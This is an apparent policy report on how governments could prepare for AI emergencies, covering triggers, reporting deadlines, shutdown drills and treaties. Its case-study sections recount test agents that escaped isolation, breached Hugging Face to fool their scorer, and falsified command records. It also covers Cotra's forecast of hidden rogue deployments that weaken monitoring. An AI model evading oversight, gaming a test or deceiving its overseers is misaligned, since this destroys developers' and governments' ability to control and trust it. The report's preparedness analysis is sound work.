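Wasil and colleagues proposed a new unit, while California gave the work to an agency that already handles wildfires. A new office deals only with AI, so a flood won't divert its director's attention. But it starts without lawyers, night staff or legal powers, and a later president can leave it unstaffed, as happened to the White House pandemic office. An established agency will probably last longer but may treat AI as a minor part of its job.

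Chatham House suggests a middle course, in which governments give their AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis and place some institute staff close to political leaders. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers that other public bodies lack. The plan depends on steady funding and on politicians settling the institutes' rivalries with other agencies. The American institute has had three names since the spring of 2025, which is a discouraging sign for the plan.

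The body that receives incident reports can be separate from the one that gives orders. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including how those run by regulators differ from those run by other agencies. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences. An AI engineer might likewise be more candid about a near miss with CAISI than with an agency that could shut down her project. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would both receive the reports and issue the orders. That would save time in an emergency, but it could discourage companies from reporting the small failures that officials would most like to learn from.

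### Triggers and their errors

Plans can use a measured capability, an incident or an official's judgement as a trigger, and each tends to fail in a different way.

A capability trigger is a test result, such as a model copying itself to a new server in more than one test in ten. Officials could act on it before an incident occurs. The usual error is a false alarm, because dangerous models are presumably rare. Suppose ten models in every thousand are dangerous, and a test flags nine of them along with 5 percent of the harmless ones. About 50 of the 59 flagged models, or roughly five in six, would be harmless. That many false alarms would be tolerable if an alarm leads to a second test and a phone call, but not if it leads to a shutdown.

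Thresholds can also stop measuring what their drafters cared about. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules that fail because of careless drafting or a change in technology. California's law and the FRONTIER Act are vulnerable to this because they use a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, as a proxy for how dangerous a model is, to decide which developers have duties. If a company learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, that model could fall outside the rules.

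An incident trigger depends on an event, which officials can usually prove and would find hard to invent. Its weakness is that it comes late, and how late depends on the event the drafters chose. Three of the four incidents in California's law involve harm that has already occurred. The Kill Switch Act's list, as Anadolu reports it, includes a system altering its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. A system would normally need access to its weights before it could copy itself, so an official who learned of that access might still prevent an escape.

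Some harms vary in severity, so their triggers need a severity threshold. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes a study, which included interviews with 25 experts, whose researchers want the British government to set monitoring indicators and severity thresholds for AI-driven disinformation during a crisis. Choosing the measure would be difficult, because officials need to know how many people followed a fake evacuation map, and it is easier to count how many viewed it.

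A judgement trigger lets an official act on an assessment of the danger, as the FRONTIER Act and Britain's emergency law do. It can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee, but it is also open to abuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyber intrusion, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He was criticising the Kill Switch Act, which at least requires an official to find that an incident has occurred, so his warning applies more strongly to a law without that requirement.

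Chatham House proposes that emergency powers should start automatically under predefined conditions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency. Automatic triggers would make it harder for an official to invent an emergency, but also harder to ignore a false alarm. A better arrangement might match each trigger to a different response. A company could be required to call the government after a worrying test result, and officials could demand logs and impose a short suspension after an incident. A longer order would need an official's written judgement and lapse unless the official renewed it.

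### One scenario or any emergency

RAND's exercise and Wasil and colleagues' paper start from particular AI scenarios, while Britain's emergency law, China's national plan and the American act of 2022 cover many kinds of emergency. A general plan works even when nobody knows whether AI caused the event, and officials use it often enough to remember it, but it is weakest in the hours before any harm occurs. A scenario plan can cover those hours if its writers anticipated the right scenario.

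Governments can combine a general emergency plan with an AI-specific one, as Australia did for cyber incidents by adding an annex to its general framework. An AI annex could be a few pages long and cover only what the general plan leaves out. Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The distinction would help officials decide whether to spend heavily on containment or concentrate on protecting whatever the system might attack. They probably couldn't tell which kind of incident they were facing in the first few hours, so the annex would have to direct them to start both.

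### Duties on government or on developers

The two federal planning laws put duties only on officials, which avoids conflict with industry. But officials can't produce a company's logs or build its shutdown switch themselves, so California's law and the Kill Switch Act put duties on developers as well.

Thierer objects that duties on developers will create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies aiming for the legal minimum when they might otherwise compete to be safest. This worry is reasonable for detailed safety standards but less convincing for a duty to be able to shut a system down, because customers can't easily compare companies' shutdown procedures and so give them little reason to compete. Competition has also weakened some voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's former pledge to pause development.

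RAND put similar choices to 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the three rounds, held online in January and February 2025. The experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of measures meant to make an AI-caused catastrophe less likely.

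The panel rated most categories as uncertain on both counts, and by the end it had grown more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. It found incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. The experts also thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on steps that don't need federal action, such as disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours that protect researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

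Experts in a larger survey were more favourable to audits. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that more than 60 percent of them agreed on three measures across all four risk areas covered: incident reports and security information sharing, outside audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. That survey asked whether a measure would be effective and technically feasible, whereas RAND's panel considered legal and policy measures, which also need political support. An expert could therefore believe that audits work and still doubt that Congress should or would require them.

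RAND's results are a limited guide for emergency planners because the study was about preventing a catastrophe and offers little evidence on how to respond to one. The panel also had only 24 people, and Delphi panels tend to converge, so the growing scepticism may partly reflect the experts' influence on one another. They gave their answers before California and New York passed their laws and more than a year before the Hugging Face breach. The panel has been right so far that comprehensive federal law would be slow to arrive, and the White House accord is the kind of voluntary measure it thought more feasible. But in November 2026 the Leadership Now Project, a business group, went further and called for mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

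Companies and civic groups could do some of the work. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises to describe three roles for them: managing technical risks, rewarding safety through markets and networks, and supporting public trust. An insurer, for example, could refuse to cover a developer that had never rehearsed a shutdown, but ordering a hosting company to disconnect a rented server would take a government's authority.

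### Preparing the response options

Proposals name response options more often than they describe them. A draft emergency order would set out in advance the legal basis, the finding an official has to make, what the company must do, which records it must keep, when the order ends and what evidence would justify a restart. During an emergency, an official would add the name of the company, the model and the facts. Drafting also helps identify missing powers, because if a lawyer can't find a legal basis for the order, legislators know which gap to close.

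Draft legislation can close such gaps only if the legislature is available to pass it. During the House's election recess in autumn 2026, leaders with a finished bill would have had to call members back, and members would still have wanted time to read it. A legislature could avoid the delay by granting a narrow power in advance, with strict conditions on its use.

A shutdown procedure needs to be rehearsed on the real system, or at least on part of it. Engineers would learn how long the last copy takes to stop, whether agents already working on customers' machines stop with it, which hospitals lose a service and whether the logs are preserved. Chatham House also recommends circuit breakers, which trip automatically when a model begins to produce a dangerous output, such as the solution to the main technical obstacle in a chemical attack. However, they catch only the dangers their designers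 anticipated.

A developer can often do something milder than shut a model down. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes a toolkit for publicly available models from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group:

- Block suspicious users, or admit only people on an approved list.
- Limit how often each user can query the model.
- Disable particular capabilities or features.
- Forbid certain uses, such as running critical infrastructure.
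- Withdraw the model completely if nothing milder would work.

The right limit depends on the misuse. If a gang were using a model to write phishing emails, a cap on queries would slow the gang down, because it needs many emails. The cap would not stop someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen, so the developer would have to disable answers on that subject. These limits also need preparation. A list of verified customers, made in advance, might have kept some of Anthropic's users connected during the June 2026 export controls.

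A model inside a developer's laboratory has no outside users to limit, so the equivalent step is to remove its internet access, passwords or computing power. Engineers should practise this too, because the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test.

Each expert on a roster should have a contract, a security clearance and a phone number that someone answers at night. Officials also need to know which companies each expert has worked for, because frontier developers employ so many specialists. Asking one company's staff to examine a competitor's model would expose trade secrets, so academics and government testers are a safer first choice.

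### After a model's weights are public

Many of these options stop working once a developer or a thief has published a model's weights. Tech Policy Press calls the ability to use the toolkit on such models minimal or non-existent.

| Response option | What it can do once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Limits on users, queries or functions | Affect only the developer's own service |
| Developer's shutdown procedure | Stops only the copies the developer runs |
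| Circuit breakers inside the model | May remain in some copies, but users can try to remove them |
| Emergency order to the developer | Can stop further releases, not existing copies |
| Emergency order to a hosting company | Can stop copies on its machines, if the law allows the order |
| Draft legislation | Can restrict hosting and use, but is hard to enforce on private computers |
| Expert roster | Still useful for diagnosis and defence |
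| International protocols | Still useful for warnings and requests to disconnect servers |

Many people would have to rent the expensive hardware that a large model needs, so an order to hosting companies is worth preparing even though the Kill Switch Act largely leaves them out. The order would not reach a small model on someone's own computer. Governments would then have to rely on patched software, DNA screening and other defences against attacks. A stolen model is slightly easier to deal with while only the thief has it, because diplomats or intelligence agencies may still be able to act against one holder.

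### Chatham House's ready-made agreements

Chatham House's "off-the-shelf" treaties would be drafted in advance for governments to adopt when needed, much as draft orders are prepared for a lead agency. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft existed years before enough governments supported it, so they could adopt it relatively quickly once they did.

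The researchers set three conditions for such a draft. States must agree early on its scope, main obligations and wording, and they must be ready to use existing enforcement bodies. The text must also be modular, so that governments can use the parts that fit the crisis and amend it later. The drafters could leave detailed questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty until governments approve the text. This would make the draft easier to write, but those questions are the most likely to divide governments in a crisis.

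The Kigali comparison makes the task look easier than it is, because governments there were amending the Montreal Protocol, a treaty almost thirty years old, and AI has no such treaty. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents, and that countries have no standard protocol for reporting incidents to one another.

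Chatham House also proposes measures that would be quicker to use. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Governments would agree in advance on red lines, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, and crossing one would activate a protocol for reporting the threat. Officials would also need private back-channels, because multilateral meetings move too slowly for an emergency. These measures would help more than a treaty in the first few days, but a treaty could keep governments cooperating after the danger had passed.

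The researchers count Canada among the middle powers that could offer neutral venues for negotiations. This gives some support to the hope, expressed in the Canadian white paper, that Canada could act as a broker, although the researchers also name eight other countries.

One proposal is for technical experts from several countries to form rapid-response teams, like the medical teams that the World Health Organization convenes during outbreaks. The teams would start among allies that already trust each other, such as members of the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Allies can share secret evidence more easily, but such a team would probably exclude China. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the team would still depend on Beijing for the developer's logs.

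## Whether the plans assume too much warning

Some researchers doubt that governments will get enough warning for any of these plans to work. Their objection adds detection to the three delays in the earlier calculation of response time, and all four together must be shorter than the time the harm needs:

detection + reporting + decision + execution < time until the harm is irreversible

The earlier calculation counted time from the first sign a government could act on, but the critics count from when the danger begins. Suppose a developer takes two weeks to notice that a model has escaped, and a prepared government then needs 36 hours to respond. Cutting the officials' deliberations from six hours to one would save five of those 372 hours.

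### The case for expecting too little warning

The London roundtable of December 2025 included a closed session on AI incidents for 36 experts from 12 countries. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports the finding that detection comes too late and that incidents surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. It adds that for serious incidents, detecting a problem and then responding may be "structurally inadequate regardless of how quickly incidents are identified". If that is right, shorter reporting deadlines would not help much. But the claim came from a discussion, and The Future Society presents the session's ideas as having drawn notable support, not as a consensus.

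One reason for pessimism is that a crisis could develop quickly. In the 2024 loss-of-control scenario, a system far surpasses the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. Gruetzemacher also thinks some losses of control could happen "faster than human decision cycles".

The plans may also assume too much warning because AI agents could hide what they are doing. Cotra (2026) makes this case in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view after she helped investigate the July attack for METR. She expects very rapid progress and thinks that by about the end of February 2027 frontier agents will probably be capable of running a "rogue deployment", in which copies of themselves work inside an AI company without its knowledge. Those copies could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take over its AI research, and the company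 would have nothing to report because it would not know.

In her account, the takeover might last months and officials would still get no warning. She is not sure there will be "such a clear warning shot before it's too late". Her forecast is a judgement based on one incident, and she says the agents in July were not trying very hard to hide from human investigators. The six-month period in her forecast had not ended by early December.

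### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is the best-documented test of the criticism, because both OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on it in August. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal server that supplied software packages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

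Accounts of the attack's length differ. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 9–13 July, which fits the figure of four and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July and treats the preceding days as preparation.

Most of the damage happened within a day. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. If a company had noticed the first command immediately but taken the full 24 hours allowed by a reporting deadline, the government would have learned of the attack at least 11 hours after the agents gained that access.

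OpenAI noticed much later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests after an alert about a different break-in, on OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July, nine days after the first command, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

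By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI had done nothing to end it. METR found that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but could not establish why they had stopped. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its side, but a response plan cannot rely on the target being well defended or on the attack stopping for unknown reasons.

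So far this supports the critics. No government could have prevented the attack by deciding faster, because no government knew about it. But OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs:

- On about 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
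- On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents reached the internet again.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the message board's significance by early July. The warning time was therefore about two weeks counting from 27 June, or six days counting from 5 July.

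The legal deadlines would have started from one of these discoveries. California allows 15 days for most incidents but only 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk. New York allows 72 hours, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

| If the clock had started on | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff traced the network probing to the test | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
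| 5 July, when staff found the compromised server | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

If the reporting period had started in June or early July, the shorter deadlines would have required a report before the attack. The 15-day deadline would have expired during the attack or a week after it. If the period had started on 20 July, OpenAI could have met every deadline and the government would still have learned of the attack more than a week after its worst day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

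However, probably neither early sign would have triggered a legal deadline. Most of California's definitions require death or injury, and the Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing. Even if a report had been filed, an official reading it on 28 June would have learned that some test agents had probed a company's internal network and that its own staff saw no need to stop them. The official might well have agreed with the staff. A useful rule would have had to make agents getting round their isolation sufficient reason to suspend the test, whatever they did next.

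Shutting the models down also took longer than planners tend to assume, even though OpenAI wanted to stop them and controlled the machines they ran on. It began halting the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. It reported that all work involving that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July shut down one more version that it had missed. The earlier example allowed six hours for an order to take effect, which looks optimistic for a developer that doesn't have a complete list of what is running.

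### The Medicare portal

Every delay was longer in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. The message reached the Prime Minister's office nine days later, 93 days after the break-in.

Reporting deadlines would have changed little. If OpenAI found the break-in on 1 August, a 24-hour rule would have required a report by 2 August, still 45 days after the event. If it found the break-in on 26 August or later, its 10 September report would have met a 15-day deadline. A company can comply with a law whose deadline runs from discovery and still leave a government uninformed for almost three months. Such a law also gives the company no reason to look harder for incidents it would then have to report.

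The harm was minor, so the delay did little damage this time. If the agent had reached patients' records or left a way back in, officials could not have limited the consequences during the summer. A late warning is still useful, partly because the portal was presumably open to any other attacker who found the same weakness.

The nine days were the only delay that the Australian government could have removed on its own. A staffed contact point and a playbook would have cut them to a few hours. That would have helped, but it would have removed only a tenth of the total delay.

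The break-in came 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it within a week, the company would have known before 27 June, when it decided to let the ExploitGym run continue, that its agents were entering other organisations' systems.

### Rating the incidents on a warning scale

IST designed its warning levels for this problem of recognising a pattern early. It borrowed the approach from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. IST lists seven for loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. There are five levels above normal operation:

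| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of loss of control in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use, with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
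| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

On its own, the Hugging Face attack could count as an isolated incident, which would put it at Level 2. It could also be rated Level 1, because the agents were in an evaluation, although their victim was not. Level 4 is possible too. The agents used stolen credentials, coordinated with one another to get round controls, and disguised some of their actions, which together match at least three of IST's signs. METR found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, agents had made the record show one command while they ran another. They did this to deceive the scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same record. The attack also caused measurable harm. The only Level 4 item missing was widespread incidents, and the scale does not make clear whether a rating requires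 every item.

Level 2 seems too low for an attack by 700 cooperating agents. The Medicare break-in fits Level 2 better because it was a single incident with one clear sign and little known harm.

Together, the summer's events look like Level 3. They include the two OpenAI cases and the three intrusions that Anthropic found in its own test records, which show a similar pattern at two companies. All of these involved tests or internal models, and Level 3, read strictly, may cover only ordinary use. But companies now keep their most capable models in-house for months before releasing them, so a scale that discounts internal incidents will give late warnings.

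The rating also depends on what people have reported. The earliest Anthropic intrusion happened in April and the Medicare break-in in June. An analyst who knew about both on 1 July could have argued for raising the level ten days before the attack on Hugging Face. But nobody outside the companies knew about either, and the companies apparently didn't know yet themselves.

IST expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give officials time to watch the level rise. The summer's events partly support this, since small incidents came before the large one. Cotra's argument directly challenges this expectation, because agents that hid well would keep the level low while the danger grew.

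### Deciding faster, and stopping without a decision

The simplest reply to the critics is that a plan speeds up decisions even without warning. On 21 July a government with a playbook could have spent the day contacting other companies that used the same package server, instead of working out which agency should make the calls. It could also have had tools ready for the victim. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware, so the company switched to GLM, a Chinese model family. Officials and developers could agree beforehand on a list of verified defenders who get access without those limits.

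Response plans save less time if nobody has practised them. The Future Society's experts warned that many organisations' plans remain untested, that staff forget their training, and that rapid progress in AI makes procedures obsolete. They wanted developers to demonstrate their capacity to respond before releasing a high-risk system, and governments to have emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, since officials who are unsure of their authority lose time in a crisis.

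How quickly officials can act also depends on the evidence they wait for. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's premises reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the team had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. An emergency order has to rest on the narrower kind, because officials need to know whether agents are outside their limits and still running, and can investigate the reasons later.

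When harm takes only hours, the first decision may have to be automated. After the attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions finds something worrying. If those staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The two steps would take up to an hour, compared with the 13 hours the agents needed in July. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

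Under this rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the run continue, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that judgement in hindsight, and METR did not examine OpenAI's detection or its planned fixes.

Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework sorts out when automatic measures are suitable. Response plans are for his extremely costly incidents, since governments can only forestall those in which regaining control would be impossible. Within the costly group he distinguishes accidents from adversaries:

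- In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely for people to keep up. He recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. If a breaker itself fails, the system should disconnect.
- In an adversarial loss of control, a system is working against its overseers. He recommends deliberate escalation, in which progressively more senior officials authorise harsher steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

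He also grades containment measures by how much they disrupt everyone else. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, Class 1 measures restrict cloud regions or networks, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Officials would need extremely high confidence before ordering Class 2 measures, and he concedes that they may not reach it quickly. The criticism about warning time therefore applies most strongly to Class 2, where either an unnecessary shutdown or a failure to order a necessary one could kill a great many people.

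The Hugging Face attack was far less severe than the catastrophes he has in mind, and OpenAI could stop its agents with Class 0 measures. The attack doesn't fit neatly into either of his types, because the agents' cooperation arose by accident from a badly isolated test, but they also tampered with their own records as an adversary would. An automatic cut-off on the package server would have been sensible for either type, so a responder would not have needed to decide first which type it was.

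The attack also illustrates his warning that officials who lift containment before removing the threat return to where they started. OpenAI did roughly this in July when it rebuilt its server, resumed testing and had agents back on the internet within about a day. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. An emergency plan that ends with the shutdown would not cover this, nor would an order with no conditions for restarting.

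### Small incidents as warnings

Another reply is that the small incidents are themselves the warning. Cotra partly agrees, calling the July attack a major warning shot. It came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, caused limited damage, and left enough evidence for outsiders to reconstruct what happened, so governments can learn a lot from it. On this view, the warning time for building an agency or passing a law runs from July 2026 to the first catastrophe, and could be years.

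But a warning helps only if people hear of it and act. Two of OpenAI's teams saw the agents' message board before the attack, but neither sighting changed the decision to keep testing. Governments have been slower than companies. More than four months after the attack, Congress had not passed a shutdown power, California's version was still a draft, and Australia's reporting law was not due until 2027.

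The Future Society recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of near misses. This is a reasonable way to spare officials from too many trivial reports, but the most valuable signs in July would have fallen under voluntary reporting, which companies have reasons to avoid, including lawsuits and embarrassment. The Future Society's other suggestion would do more to address this problem. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to document their internal use of models and give regulators the records in confidence, so that an inspector could ask about an odd event without waiting for the company to classify it as an incident.

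The next warning may also be harder to see because, as Cotra points out, agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they find. Small incidents are good evidence that a danger exists, but weaker evidence that the next incident will also be small.

### Preparing for incidents that nobody sees coming

Jackson assumes that some accidents will get past every safeguard. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another will have accidents no matter how good their safety devices are, because nobody can foresee all the ways failures combine. Such systems also leave little time to notice and correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make these systems even faster and more complex.

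He compares AI incidents to fires. Some would resemble a campfire left burning in a dry forest, which starts small but can spread quickly. Others would resemble a fire at an industrial plant, which involves a wide area almost at once. A warning system can help with the campfire. With the plant, the damage depends on how far away the neighbouring buildings are and whether they are flammable, which other people decided years before.

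Resilience therefore answers the criticism differently from the other replies, because most resilience measures work whether or not anyone saw the event coming. In the July attack, for example, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and these helped the agents get in. If the owners had replaced the exposed credentials, they would have closed that route to both AI agents and human thieves, even without expecting an AI system to look for it.

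Jackson explicitly limits his argument to futures between abundance and extinction. The damaging incidents he discusses, some costing billions of dollars, fall well short of national catastrophe. He argues for resilience partly on commercial grounds, since a country that suffers less from accidents keeps more of the benefits of AI. He doesn't show that resilience measures would be enough against a system trying to take control.

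For that harder case, Gruetzemacher wants engineers to close off routes by which a system could gain irreversible control, so that an otherwise unrecoverable incident becomes very damaging but recoverable. His examples include hardware that accepts commands to autonomous machines only with cryptographic authorisation, and physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure that stay in human hands. He would also prepare society for the side effects of containment by protecting food, medicine and power supplies. This preparation also speeds up decisions, because a minister who believes that hospitals can manage for two days without a network is more likely to order the disconnection in time.

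### If capability jumps within days

Suppose a developer's research system goes from useful assistant to capable of evading its overseers in five days. A prepared government that needs 36 hours to respond can act in time only if the developer notices within the first three and a half days. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident and at least 44 days to learn of the Medicare break-in. Faster decisions by officials would help in such a case only if detection first became much faster.

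The IST levels would be little use, since a country could go from Level 2 to Level 5 in five days. Earlier incidents would help only through what people had already built in response, and measures still in a committee's draft bill would have no effect on the outcome.

Automatic stops would be fast enough even with one day's warning instead of five, because they can pause a model within an hour. But most of them depend on monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, and the system in this example has learned to fool those monitors. A trigger that the model cannot easily reach, such as the hosting company's own measurement of network traffic leaving the building, would be safer. If that trigger also disconnected the machines when it lost power or contact, a system could not defeat it just by breaking it.

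Resilience measures hold up best when warning is short, though some work better than others. Software fixes help less against an abrupt improvement in AI, because a more capable system will find flaws that nobody has fixed. OpenAI's agents did this in July, escaping through another unknown flaw days after the company had repaired the server. A valve that only a person can turn works equally well against any software. Gruetzemacher prefers defences like this, which rely on physical and mathematical limits, but they take far longer than five days to install.
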